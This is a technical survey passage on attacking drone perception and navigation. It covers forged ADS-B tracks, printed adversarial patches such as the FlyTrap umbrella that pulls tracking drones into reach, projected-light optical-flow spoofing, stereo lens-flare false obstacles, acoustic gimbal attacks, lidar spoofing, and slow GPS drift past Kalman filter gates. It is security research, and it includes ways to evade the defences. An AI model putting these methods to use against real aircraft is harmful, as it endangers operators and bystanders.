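The tests did not include invented aircraft, and the radars would have been a poor check against them because the team's setup mixed ADS-B data into both radar feeds. The DeTect radar did not measure altitude, so the team matched its tracks with ADS-B reports and copied the altitude from those. Vantis sent ADS-B data whenever it had any and used its radar only when it did not. In both cases, a forged ADS-B broadcast could have entered the data labelled as coming from radar.

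Even with fully separate sources, ACAS X selects the best available one for each aircraft and does not check whether the others agree. An ADS-B track without a matching radar track may be a forgery, or the radar may have missed the aircraft, which the DeTect radar did about a quarter of the time. Deleting every track that radar failed to confirm would therefore remove real aircraft along with false ones. Radar also produced false tracks in one North Dakota encounter, where the system correctly followed the intruder by ADS-B but showed five extra radar-based tracks of the same aircraft at wrong ranges and altitudes.

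### What a verified neural network guarantees

ACAS Xu needs particularly large score tables because they cover turns as well as climbs and descents. The inputs to its horizontal logic are the intruder's range, direction and relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they lose vertical separation. A neural network that replaces such a table may differ from it on inputs nobody has tested, so the ACAS Xu networks were among the first subjects of neural network verification, as Katz and colleagues describe.

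Testing checks a network on a finite number of inputs. Verification uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a chosen region. If N is the network, X is a set of possible encounters and Y is the set of acceptable advisories, the verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, N(x) is in Y

or to find an x for which this is false. Katz and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in level flight with the intruder below. A verifier can check that the network always advises a manoeuvre in the upward direction, for every combination of inputs that fits the description.

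The proof rules out an important kind of failure, in which a small change to an ordinary input produces an absurd advisory. But x is what the sensors report. Suppose that the intruder is really 200 feet above the drone and a forged message puts it 200 feet below. The reported encounter is in X, so the network advises a climb, as the proven property requires, and the drone climbs towards the other aircraft. The original table would also advise a climb, and a network that violated the property might be safer in this situation.

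When a sensor's error has a known limit, as with ordinary GPS noise or altitude rounding, engineers verifying the network can try to prove that its advisory is acceptable for every state within that limit of the reported one. ADS-B validation could supply a limit for range, but if the system does not check direction, there is no limit for one of the inputs that decide which way to turn. An invented aircraft has no true state, so the proof has to rely on something outside the network to reject the track. Katz and colleagues expect that certifying learned avoidance systems will require new procedures that examine the whole system around the network.

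## Physical patterns that fool learned detectors and trackers

A vision model has far more inputs than the ACAS Xu networks that engineers can verify. A 640-by-480 colour frame contains more than 900,000 numbers, and nobody can check the model's response to every combination. An attacker can search for a pattern that produces a wrong output, print it and place it where the drone's camera will record it. They need no access to the drone or its radio links.

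### How an attacker computes a pattern

A vision model's output depends on the image's pixels and the model's weights, which are numbers learned during training. Training software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. An attacker with a copy of the model can run the same calculation on the pixels and adjust the image instead of the weights until the output is wrong.

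Someone who can only place an object in the scene controls just part of the image. If x is a camera frame and δ is the pattern, the frame with the pattern in it is

x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·T(δ)

T transforms the pattern to look as it would from a particular angle and distance, in a particular light. The mask α is 1 for pixels that the pattern covers and 0 for the rest. The attacker then searches for the pattern δ that minimises

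E[L(f(x′), y)] + Σ wⱼ·Rⱼ(δ)

Here f is the vision model, y is the output the attacker wants, and L is a number that shrinks as the model's output approaches y. E is the average over many frames x and random choices of T. Each Rⱼ penalizes something that would spoil the printed pattern, such as colours a printer cannot reproduce or abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and wⱼ is the weight of that penalty.

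The choice of y determines the type of error. The attacker chooses low confidence where an object is to make the model miss it, or high confidence where there is nothing to cause a false detection. To make the model misplace an object, the attacker chooses a box of the wrong size or in the wrong position.

Researchers call the average "expectation over transformation", and it lets a pattern work outside the computer. A pattern fitted to one image can depend on exact pixel values that change as soon as the drone moves. Averaging removes that dependence but weakens the pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much weaker patterns became, using simulated images of vehicles with patterns on top. A pattern fitted to a single image made a model that labels every pixel lose 47% of the vehicle's pixels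 outside the area the pattern covered. One pattern for all vehicles and viewpoints removed only 6.5% of those pixels, or 3% if it also had to be printable.

Distance weakens a pattern further by blurring its detail. If each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of the vehicle, a pattern two metres wide spans about 36 pixels, and the camera averages out any detail smaller than a pixel. In the simulation, the printable pattern succeeded 69% of the time when the camera was almost directly overhead at a height of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees from overhead.

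### From a wrong output to a flight error

The consequences depend on what the flight software does with the model's output.

| What the model does | What a pattern could cause | Possible flight error |
|---|---|---|
| Detects objects | A missed obstacle or an invented one | Hitting the obstacle, or swerving or descending for no reason |
| Tracks a target | A box that shrinks or moves to something else | Flying too close, or following the wrong target |
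| Estimates depth or the drone's own motion | A surface at the wrong distance, or a wrong distance travelled | Braking too late, or drifting off the route |
| Recognises a landing site | An unsafe surface accepted, or a pad in the wrong place | Landing on an obstacle or beside the pad |

Researchers have tested these possibilities unevenly, and the best flight evidence concerns tracking. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that Nemcovsky and colleagues used a pattern to attack visual odometry in simulation and in real-world experiments. A well-known attack on drones' depth cameras uses projected light instead of a printed pattern. Sharifi and colleagues list unsafe landing approaches caused by adversarial markers among the dangers, but don't say how often they would occur.

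*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025) examines trojan attacks, in which someone tampers with a landing model during training so that a chosen trigger later produces a wrong output. A physical pattern can fool a model that was trained without tampering, so the attacker doesn't need access to the training process.

Fooling one model does not guarantee a flight error. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They found that an error matters only if it survives sensor fusion and later software stages, and that it often has to last for many frames.

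If a pattern hides an obstacle in 90% of frames and the software checks eight frames a second, the obstacle would stay hidden for a full second only 43% of the time, assuming independent misses. Real misses tend to cluster because consecutive frames show the pattern from nearly the same angle. Tracking software that bridges short gaps between detections helps the drone keep track of a real obstacle, but it can also preserve a false one between false detections.

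### Hiding vehicles from the air

Most early attacks on aerial cameras tried to hide vehicles. Den Hollander and colleagues found that their patterns worked less well from further away. Du and colleagues placed printed patterns on car roofs or on the ground around parked cars. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), this reduced the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present, by 25% to 85%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) offered a common way to compare such attacks. *CBA* (2023) hid parked aircraft by changing only the background around them.

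Hartnett and colleagues tested printed patterns on overhead detectors and concluded that real-world attacks were much harder than earlier work had suggested.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared digital and printed patterns using YOLOv3, an older detector. When the patterns were added to images digitally, those around the car cut the objectness score by 86% and those on the roof by 73%. In printed tests filmed from a building about 40 metres up, roof patterns worked better, cutting the score by 66% to 80%, compared with 25% to 57% for patterns around the car. In a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres, roof patterns cut the score by 25% to 79%. The table of physical results cites earlier work and the design closely follows that of Du and colleagues, so the two studies' figures may not be independent.

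Woo and Lee also tried adding simulated rain, fog and other weather to the average during optimisation. They concluded that it did not help, because the resulting patterns generally reduced objectness by less than patterns optimised without weather. But the patterns optimised with weather lowered the detector's overall accuracy, their other measure, by more in all six comparisons.

Covering part of a car can confuse a detector even without an optimised pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the accuracy score from 56% to 20%, and the optimised one cut it to 6%. Shrestha and colleagues compared their patterns with ordinary decals of the same size and found that optimisation added at most 2.6 percentage points to the attack's success rate on any of the four detectors they tested. Without this comparison, researchers may credit the optimisation with an effect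 that any large sticker would have.

Shrestha and colleagues then stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to represent 21 to 49 metres. None of the 21 attempts hid the vehicle from the detector. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 straight failures is (1 − p)²¹, which is 5% when p is 13.3%. A rate above 13.3% is therefore unlikely, but the test does not rule out the 12.1% rate from the simulation.

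The attacks in these studies targeted surveillance models that detect vehicles or parked aircraft. Hiding a car from such a model could ruin a surveillance mission, but it does not change the drone's flight path unless the flight software uses the detections to steer.

### FlyTrap and the drones that follow people

A drone that follows a person uses a vision model to estimate the person's position from camera images, then steers according to that estimate. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this. A second drone carries printed patterns into the victim drone's view, which changes the estimate and therefore the victim's path. The researchers demonstrated the attack in physical flights.

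In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that made a drone fly towards the person it was following. Many such drones do not measure the distance to the person directly. The tracking model stores an image of the target at the start, finds the best match in each new frame and draws a box around it. The flight software moves the drone to keep the box centred and the same size. If the box shrinks, the software treats the person as moving away and flies the drone closer.

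A camera with focal length f, in pixels, shows a person of height h at distance d₀ as f·h/d₀ pixels tall. The person then opens an umbrella of width u, and the pattern confines the box to a fraction r of that width. At distance d, the box is r·f·u/d pixels long. The drone approaches until this equals the original height, which gives

d = r·(u/h)·d₀

If the person is 1.7 metres tall, the umbrella is one metre wide, and the box covers half its width, a drone that started 12 metres away will stop at about 3.5 metres. (Xie and colleagues define shrinkage by area but treat it as a length in their derivation, so they overstate the effect when they say that halving the area halves the distance. It reduces the distance only to about 71%.)

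With a fixed r, the drone stops at a fixed distance. It comes within reach only if the box covers less and less of the umbrella as the drone approaches. The team therefore simulated a series of shrinking distances and averaged over them when optimising the pattern, along with small errors in pointing the umbrella and changes in brightness, contrast and colour. As the drone gets closer, its camera picks out finer detail, and the tracker moves to a smaller part of the pattern.

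The team made patterns for four open-source trackers: MixFormer, which uses the transformer architecture, and three versions of the older SiamRPN design. They first tested the patterns on recorded video. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box was small enough, stayed inside the umbrella and had high enough confidence. The final score was the average success rate over a range of size and confidence limits.

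The patterns optimised for a shrinking distance scored 54% on average, compared with 34% for patterns made without that step and 36% for an ordinary photograph of the person. Their highest score was 79%, on MixFormer. On one version of SiamRPN, the photograph scored slightly higher than the pattern, 37% to 36%. In videos with a new person in a new place, the patterns' average fell to 34% and the photograph's to 13%.

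The next test included the feedback between the tracker and the drone's position. For safety, the drone did not fly. Instead, an experimenter carried it forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. The team tested each of the four trackers from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. They counted how often the drone came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun; within 6 metres, where an attack with projected light becomes possible; and within half a metre, where a person could hit it.

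Every run ended within 9 metres, but some started closer than that, so this result means little. Patterns optimised for a shrinking distance brought the drone within half a metre in every run with the two trackers on which the team tested them, while patterns made without that step never brought it that close. The team carried the drone rather than flying it, so the runs tested the tracker and the geometry but not wind, braking or any obstacle avoidance that might have stopped a drone in flight.

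The team also flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing what software was inside them.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started closer | Started closer | 8 of 10 |

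On the controller screen, DJI's tracking box shrank onto a small part of the umbrella, which caused the Mini 4 Pro to fly forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5. In separate demonstrations, the team caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella. In an interview for *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), Xie said that pulling a drone in was much more dangerous than making it lose its target. An operator can select a lost target again, but cannot easily recover a drone caught in a net.

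Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, which the team had made for MixFormer without the shrinking-distance step, looked like a small standing person. The patterns that had done best against known trackers failed on drones whose trackers the team didn't know. None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so covering the person was not enough. But no comparison flight used an umbrella with an ordinary picture of a person, so the flights do not show how much the optimisation contributed.

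FlyTrap is still the clearest evidence that a printed pattern can change the flight of a drone on sale today. The attack applies to drones that estimate distance from the size of the bounding box around the person they are following, at ranges of up to about 20 metres for consumer models. A drone that measured distance independently of the box could detect that the person had not moved away.

### Cameras that look for other aircraft

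No published study appears to have tested whether a physical pattern can fool a camera system that detects other aircraft for collision avoidance. Kapoor and colleagues tested one such system, ViSafe, with different backgrounds and encounter angles, but not against an attacker. *AVOIDDS* (2023) provides images of aircraft in varied conditions and a simulator that measures how detection errors affect collision avoidance. Both would suit an adversarial test, although the benchmark was built to study ordinary conditions.

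*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a system in which a network draws a box around the intruder, and every later step depends on that box. If a pattern kept the network from drawing the box, the avoidance software would not react to the intruder. If the pattern shrank the box, software that estimates distance from the box's size could place the intruder too far away and respond late.

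Results for cars seen from above do not show how likely this is, because collision avoidance cameras have to detect aircraft from much further away, when a pattern covers very few pixels. If each pixel covers half a thousandth of a radian, it spans 25 centimetres at 500 metres, so a two-metre pattern would be eight pixels wide. ViSafe's greyscale images would also remove any effect that depends on colour.

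A pattern on a roof or in a field could be much larger and closer than one on another aircraft. Because ViSafe uses ground texture to cancel the camera's motion, such a pattern might cause a false detection or hide a real intruder in front of it. Testing this would require video and the complete system, since a still image would bypass the steps most likely to reject the error.

### Defences and attackers who know about them

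Consistency checks compare a model's output with its earlier outputs or with a second model's. Xie and colleagues tested two of them, PercepGuard and VOGUES, on recorded video. PercepGuard checks whether the last ten boxes have the shape and movement expected of a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate person detector's output and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally.

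| What the camera recorded | PercepGuard alarms | VOGUES alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| A plain umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| A pattern made without considering the defence | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| A pattern made to evade the defence | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The team added the checks to the optimisation so that the attack would evade them, aiming for a box with human proportions and, for VOGUES, a natural pose and a matching output from the second detector. The attack's score on MixFormer fell only from 79% to 77% with PercepGuard and to 69% with VOGUES. VOGUES still raised many alarms, but it raised even more for a plain umbrella, so tightening the settings to catch the attack would also interrupt ordinary flights.

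A third defence, VisionGuard, looks for unexpected changes in the drone's own motion. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every setting tested, even those that raised false alarms during ordinary tracking. The pattern pulled the drone in smoothly, so the drone moved much as it would when following someone walking away.

Input filtering blurs or compresses the image before the model processes it, to remove the fine detail that an attack may depend on. It takes little enough computation to run on a small drone, but an attacker who knows the filter g can replace f(x′) with f(g(x′)) in the optimisation and find a pattern that survives filtering. Xie and colleagues consider filtering ineffective against patterns optimised over a wide range of transformations. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that printable patterns could also be harder to locate, because they contain less of the fine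 detail that some filters detect, but they did not test this.

Other filters try to find the pattern and paint over it in the image. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) describes one for drones that works with any detector and needs no retraining. Sharifi and colleagues put the reduction in attack success at about 30%, so most attacks still work.

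Adversarial training changes the model itself. Developers look for the weights w that minimise

E[max L(w, x, δ)]

where L is now the model's error on image x with pattern δ, the maximum is over the patterns an attacker could use, and E is the average over training images. In practice, the software attacks the model repeatedly during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. This makes training expensive and often reduces accuracy on ordinary images. It also protects best against the kinds of pattern that developers included. Once training is finished, however, the model can run at its normal speed, which suits a drone with little computing power.

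Researchers have adapted this approach to several aerial tasks. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) applies it to detecting runways. *ARMOR* (2026) applies it to detecting cars with little training data and tests it against attackers who know the defence. This is the right test because a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once someone buys the drone and examines its software.

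Certified defences come with a proof that no pattern below a certain size can change the output. One type, designed for classifying images, splits the image into many small pieces, classifies each piece separately, and chooses the class with the most votes. If a pattern can touch at most k pieces, it can switch at most k votes from the winning class to another. A lead of more than 2k votes therefore guarantees the result, whatever the pattern looks like and whatever the attacker knows. The drawbacks are that the model must run on many pieces and that each piece contains less information than the full image.

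This guarantee is hard to extend to FlyTrap, where the tracker still labels the target correctly but draws the box too small. Xie and colleagues knew of no certified defence or adversarial training designed for this type of tracker. They found a defence that cleans each frame before tracking, but it targets changes to individual pixels. It is also too slow for a drone in flight, because a slow tracker can lose its target even without an attack.

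Sharifi and colleagues found that researchers had tested few vision defences on real drone hardware, where vibration blurs the images and the flight software needs results immediately. Most studies also measure detection accuracy rather than the effect on the flight. A simpler option for landing pads is to choose markings that the model recognises reliably in poor light or from an awkward angle, but operators can't control the appearance of a customer's yard or the paint on another aircraft.

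## Light, infrared and sound attacks on optical sensors

Light and sound can corrupt a sensor's measurements, whereas the FlyTrap umbrella causes an error only when the tracking model interprets an accurate camera image. A moving projection can make still ground appear to move, and a tone can turn the camera away from the person it is following. These attacks can also work on software that contains no learned model.

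### How a moving pattern moves a drone

Many small drones hold their position with a downward-facing camera. According to *BatMobility* (2023), these optical flow sensors remain the most common and cheapest way for a small drone to steady itself without GPS.

If a point on the ground is a horizontal distance X from the spot directly below the camera, it appears in the image at a distance from the centre of

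u = f·X/h

where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the camera's height. When the drone moves at speed v, X changes at that rate, so the point slides across the image at f·v/h pixels per second. Dividing by f gives the flow as an angle, v/h radians per second. The software subtracts the part caused by the drone's own rotation and multiplies the rest by the height to get the ground speed. The height has to come from another sensor. PX4's *Optical Flow* recommends a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light.

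This calculation assumes that the ground is still. Suppose a drone is hovering 2 metres above a bare floor, and someone projects a pattern onto the floor and slides it east at 0.5 metres per second. The camera measures a flow of 0.5/2 = 0.25 radians per second. With a focal length of 400 pixels and 30 frames a second, the pattern shifts by about 3 pixels per frame. The images would look the same if the pattern were still and the drone were drifting west at 0.5 metres per second, so the software computes that velocity.

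The autopilot then flies east to cancel the drift. Once the drone is moving east at 0.5 metres per second, the pattern stops moving in the image, and the software computes that the drone is hovering. If the pattern keeps moving for ten seconds, the drone will end up about 5 metres from where it started. In one respect this is easier than steering with false GPS signals, which the spoofer has to keep adjusting, because the drone settles at the pattern's speed on its own.

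Most floors have some texture, so the software also tracks points outside the attacker's pattern. If a share p of the tracked points are on the pattern, and the software averages all the points, the drone settles at p times the pattern's speed. The attacker therefore has the most control when the floor is bare. Bare floors are also where the sensor works worst without an attack. *BatMobility* notes that optical flow fails in the dark and over surfaces such as smooth concrete.

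### The 2016 experiments

Davidson, Wu and colleagues introduced this way of steering a drone in *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks* (2016). They studied it in simulation and then demonstrated it on two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter.

Their target was the Lucas–Kanade method, a conventional way to calculate optical flow. It assumes that a point keeps the same brightness as it moves, which gives one equation for each pixel:

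A·Δx + B·Δy + C = 0

Here Δx and Δy are the shift between frames, A and B are the rates at which brightness changes across and down the image, and C is the change in that pixel's brightness between frames. One equation cannot determine two unknowns, so the method combines the equations from a small patch of pixels and finds the shift that fits them best. This works well at corners, where brightness changes in both directions, so the software finds corners first.

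Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, describe an experiment in which researchers projected laser grids onto ground with various textures. The drones' software detected features of the grids as corners. When the researchers moved the grids, the drones moved to compensate for drift that was not happening.

The attack works best close to the ground. Zhou, Yan and colleagues, who later attacked drones with projected light from further away, describe the 2016 work as indoor control from at most 3 metres. Zhang and colleagues also associate attacks on downward cameras with low altitudes and indoor flight. This is largely because the camera sees a wider area as the drone climbs. A camera with a focal length of 400 pixels and an image 320 pixels wide sees a strip of ground 0.8 times as wide as the camera's height above it. The strip is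 1.6 metres wide from a height of 2 metres and 48 metres wide from 60 metres, so filling a square view from the greater height means covering 900 times the area.

Daylight is an even bigger obstacle. A bright office projector emits about 3,000 lumens, which adds about 1,200 lux when spread over a square 1.6 metres wide, and about 1 lux over a square 48 metres wide. Direct sunlight provides about 100,000 lux. A laser grid stands out better because it concentrates its light into thin lines, but it still has to supply enough of the points the sensor tracks.

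Davidson and colleagues proposed replacing the average with a vote, using an algorithm called RANSAC. The software repeatedly picks a few points at random, calculates the motion they imply and counts how many other points match it. It keeps the motion with the most matches. If 40% of the points follow the pattern and 60% follow the floor, averaging would move the drone at 40% of the pattern's speed, while a successful vote would leave it in place. But if most of the points follow the pattern, the vote makes the error worse, because the drone follows the pattern at full speed. The team also designed a weighted version that they found more robust.

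Adding a second sensor helps only if the same pattern cannot fool both. PX4 plans to support two optical flow sensors from version 1.17. If the navigation filter rejects one sensor's measurements while still using the other's, it treats the first as faulty, stops using it and tries it again later. Two cameras pointed at the same patch of floor would report the same false motion, so neither would appear faulty. If one had a wider lens, the attacker would have to project the pattern over a larger area, and if one pointed in another direction, the attacker would need a separate projection.

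### Infrared lights and learned optical flow

Neural networks that estimate optical flow also match the appearance of points between frames. *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to disrupt this matching with light that people cannot see. The researchers attached nine infrared lights to a plastic plate and moved it along a track in front of a fixed camera. The lights changed brightness between frames, which violated the assumption that a moving point keeps its brightness.

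The team first searched for effective combinations by repeatedly altering the best ones they had found. This was too slow to do while the plate was moving, so they trained a small network on the results to choose each new combination in real time. They tested the attack on two widely used optical-flow networks, RAFT and PWC-Net.

The main score, called invisibility, is close to 1 when the network's output shows no motion. In one comparison, RAFT scored 0.91 to 0.94 under attack, depending on how many iterations it ran. It already scored 0.81 to 0.90 without the attack, probably because most of the image was a still background. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the lights hid 90% of the plate's motion.

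Faster movement weakened the attack. RAFT's score fell from 0.93 when the plate moved at 6 centimetres per second to 0.84 at 33 centimetres per second, which is slower than walking pace. Bright surroundings also made the attack harder, because the lights contributed less to the plate's appearance. Distance made little difference, but the team tested only distances from 30 to 120 centimetres.

You et al. tested the attack on a stationary camera that had to find one moving object. They did not test it on an aircraft, where the whole scene shifts in the camera's view as the drone moves. Their results suggest that an object carrying lights could partly hide its motion from a fixed camera, but they do not show that a drone would misjudge its own speed. An intruder could in principle use such lights against a system like ViSafe, which compares frames to make moving aircraft stand out, but at several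 hundred metres the lights would cover very few pixels.

A filter that blocks infrared would stop most of this light from reaching the image sensor. You et al. argue that most cameras lack one because they have to work in low light. But ordinary colour cameras generally have one, so the attack is more relevant to cameras made for night flying, where the filter would also block useful light.

### False obstacles in stereo cameras

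Many drones avoid obstacles using two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the left and right images, while a distant one appears in almost the same place. If the horizontal positions are pₗ and pᵣ, the cameras are a distance b apart and the focal length is f, the object's distance is

z = f·b/(pₗ − pᵣ)

If two cameras are 0.1 metres apart and have a focal length of 800 pixels, an object 8 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between their images. If the software matches two unrelated bright spots, one in each image, whose positions differ by 160 pixels, it will calculate that there is an obstacle half a metre away.

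Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) caused such mismatches with two projectors in *DoubleStar*. In one version, a different projector looks brighter to each camera, and the software treats the brightest spots as one object. Another version uses lens flare, the coloured spots that appear when strong light reflects between the parts of a lens. The software matches a flare spot in one image with a flare spot in the other, although there is no object at either position.

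The team tested the attack on a flying DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2 and two stereo cameras made for robots. It worked from up to 15 metres away at night and 8 metres by day, and the false obstacles appeared between 0.5 and 16 metres away. In one daytime test, projectors 7 metres from the DJI drone made a false obstacle appear half a metre from it. The lights could make the drone stop suddenly or drift away. Its pilot could not fly through the false obstacle, because obstacle avoidance takes priority over the controls.

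Zhou and colleagues did not need a copy of the drone's software, and unlike the infrared study, theirs included a real flight. But the attacker has to keep two lights on a moving target, and the light is easy to see. Coatings that reduce reflections inside the lens weaken the flare version of the attack, though strong white light still leaves a green spot. The coatings do not protect against the version that uses the beams directly. A radar or ultrasonic sensor could check whether anything solid is there, but it would add weight and use more power.

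### Sound that turns the camera

A gimbal is a motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. Its own gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass that moves sideways when the drone rotates, and the sensor converts that movement into a rotation rate. Sound near the mass's natural frequency can also shake it, so the gyroscope reports a rotation that is not happening. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues describe how researchers had already used this effect on a flight gyroscope to crash a drone they had built themselves.

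The sound vibrates thousands of times a second, but the false rotation can be slow enough for the gimbal's motors to follow. This happens because the electronics read the gyroscope only at intervals. If the sound has frequency f and the electronics take s readings a second, the readings appear to oscillate at

|f − n·s|

where n is the whole number that makes the result smallest. At 1,000 readings a second, a tone of 20,001 hertz would look like a rotation that swings back and forth once a second. Film can make a fast wheel appear to turn slowly for the same reason.

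*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) used this to make a drone follow the wrong person. The attack reversed the false signal whenever it began to turn the camera the wrong way, so the swings added up to a turn in one direction. A tracker searches for its target near where the target was in the previous frame, and if the camera turns quickly, another person may appear there instead.

On one of the two commercial gimbals the team measured, sound could turn the camera sideways at up to 135 degrees per second, or 4.5 degrees per frame at 30 frames a second. If two people stand 2 metres apart, 10 metres from the drone, the angle between them is about 11 degrees, so at that speed the camera would turn from one to the other in less than three frames.

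An attacker would first study an identical gimbal to learn how it responds to sound. During the attack, software tracks the positions of the drone, its real target and a second person, predicts what the drone's tracker will do, and updates the sound four times a second. The software also needs the camera's direction. The main version of the attack assumes that someone has secretly attached a small device with a sound source and a motion sensor to the drone. The second person has to be close to the real target, in a direction in which the gimbal turns easily.

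The team tested five published trackers in simulation and on the bench, and the drone's own tracker in flight. They left the drones unnamed at the manufacturer's request.

| Test | Sound source | Switched to the wrong target | Switched or lost the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five trackers and two gimbals | Simulated | 75.0% | 93.6% |
| Bench, five trackers | Attached to the drone | 39 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
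| Bench, five trackers | Speaker about 10 cm away | 42 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| In flight, built-in tracker | Attached to the drone | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.5% in physical tests, but 100 of the 110 trials took place on a bench. The other ten were flights, which are the best evidence about a real drone. In these, the drone hovered at about 5 metres with the sound source attached to its gimbal. The flights show that sound can mislead a commercial tracker in the air, but not that someone on the ground could do it.

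The bench tests with a speaker also leave open whether an attacker needs physical access, although the team concludes from them that one does not. The speaker produced about 110 decibels at 10 centimetres. Sound pressure falls in proportion to distance, so reaching the same level from 10 metres away would take a source 10,000 times as powerful, and more still because air absorbs some of the high-pitched sound. Li and colleagues suggest that long-range sound emitters or lasers could work from more than 100 metres, but they did not test either.

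In simulated flights without an attack, strong wind made the SORT tracker lose its target in 75% of trials, so its losses under attack are weak evidence of the sound's effect. Wind also made the KCF tracker switch targets in 17.6% of trials. The two SiamRPN trackers never failed without an attack, but sound made them switch targets in 83% to 97% of trials. They recognise targets by appearance, which apparently helped them lock onto the second person when a simpler tracker would have lost both.

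Switching became less common when the drone was higher and people looked smaller, and when the camera recorded 60 frames a second instead of 30, because the image shifted half as far between frames. Manufacturers could reduce the effect by insulating the gyroscope from sound or by filtering out the vibration before the electronics take their readings. Li and colleagues consider these changes costly, since they often require redesigning the gimbal, and therefore more realistic for future drones than for those already in use.

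### Dazzled cameras and false lidar returns

The simplest optical attack is to shine a bright light into the lens. A camera pixel typically stores brightness as a number up to 255, and once it reaches that maximum, more light does not change it. Part of the image turns white, and software cannot restore what was there. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues review experiments in which researchers used bright LEDs to blind car cameras and hide real objects.

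A drone in flight is harder to dazzle than a parked car because the attacker has to keep the light on a small, moving lens. The drone can also easily detect a white image, much as it can detect GPS jamming. A filter can block a laser of a known colour, but it cannot block white light without darkening the whole image. If one camera is dazzled, the drone can use a second camera facing another way.

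Attacks on lidar can add objects as well as hide them. A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns, which gives a distance of

d = c·t/2

where c is the speed of light. The echo from a wall 15 metres away takes 100 nanoseconds. If a false pulse reaches the sensor after 20 nanoseconds, the lidar may record an object 3 metres away. In other experiments, researchers jammed a car's lidar with laser pulses until it reported no objects around it.

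Most of this evidence comes from self-driving cars, and Zhang and colleagues found that lidar spoofing has become harder even on those. An attacker can inject only a limited number of points, within a narrow angle, and creating a false object less than 5 metres away is still difficult with modern sensors. Newer lidars check the timing of echoes or code their pulses, so an attacker who cannot predict a pulse's timing or code cannot easily produce a matching echo.

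Scanning lidars like those on cars are usually too large and expensive for small drones, but many drones use a simpler lidar that points down to measure height. A false height reading would also distort the speed that the drone calculates from its camera using optical flow. If the sensor read 4 metres when the drone was at 2, the calculated speed would double. The car experiments did not test these height sensors.

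## Cross-checking sensors and detecting spoofing

A false reading can look normal on its own but contradict the drone's other sensors. If GPS shows the drone jumping 50 metres east in a second but the accelerometers register no movement, one of them is wrong. An autopilot can check for such contradictions in the filter that combines its sensor data, although an attacker who moves the false position slowly may stay within the filter's limits.

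### How a filter accepts or rejects a measurement

The Kalman filter's test starts with the innovation, the gap between the reading and the prediction:

ν = z − h(x̂)

Here z is the measurement, x̂ is the predicted state of the aircraft, and h converts that state into the reading the sensor should give. For a GPS position, h picks out the position from the state.

Good measurements rarely match the prediction exactly, so the filter also computes how much the innovation normally varies. This is its covariance:

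S = H·P·Hᵀ + R

P is the uncertainty of the predicted state, R is the sensor's noise, and H describes how the expected reading changes when the state changes. The filter accepts the measurement if

νᵀ·S⁻¹·ν ≤ γ

With no attack and correct noise settings, the left side follows a chi-square distribution, so engineers can set the limit γ from the share of good measurements they are willing to reject. When the measurement is a single number, the left side is ν²/S. A limit of 9 then accepts measurements within three standard deviations of the prediction, which includes 99.7% of good ones.

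Suppose a drone is hovering, and consider only its east–west position. The prediction has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres and the GPS fix one of 2 metres, so

S = 1.5² + 2² = 6.25

The innovation's variance, S, is 6.25 square metres, so its standard deviation is 2.5 metres. The filter accepts any fix within 7.5 metres of the prediction, then moves its estimate by 36% of the innovation (P/S = 2.25/6.25).

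If a spoofer suddenly shifts the GPS position 50 metres east, ν²/S is 2,500/6.25 = 400, and the filter rejects the fix. But while the filter is rejecting fixes, P grows and the limit widens. If P grows by 0.81 square metres a second, the growth that accepted fixes offset in normal operation to hold P at 2.25, the filter will accept the 50-metre error after about five and a half minutes. PX4's reset to the satellite position could introduce the error sooner.

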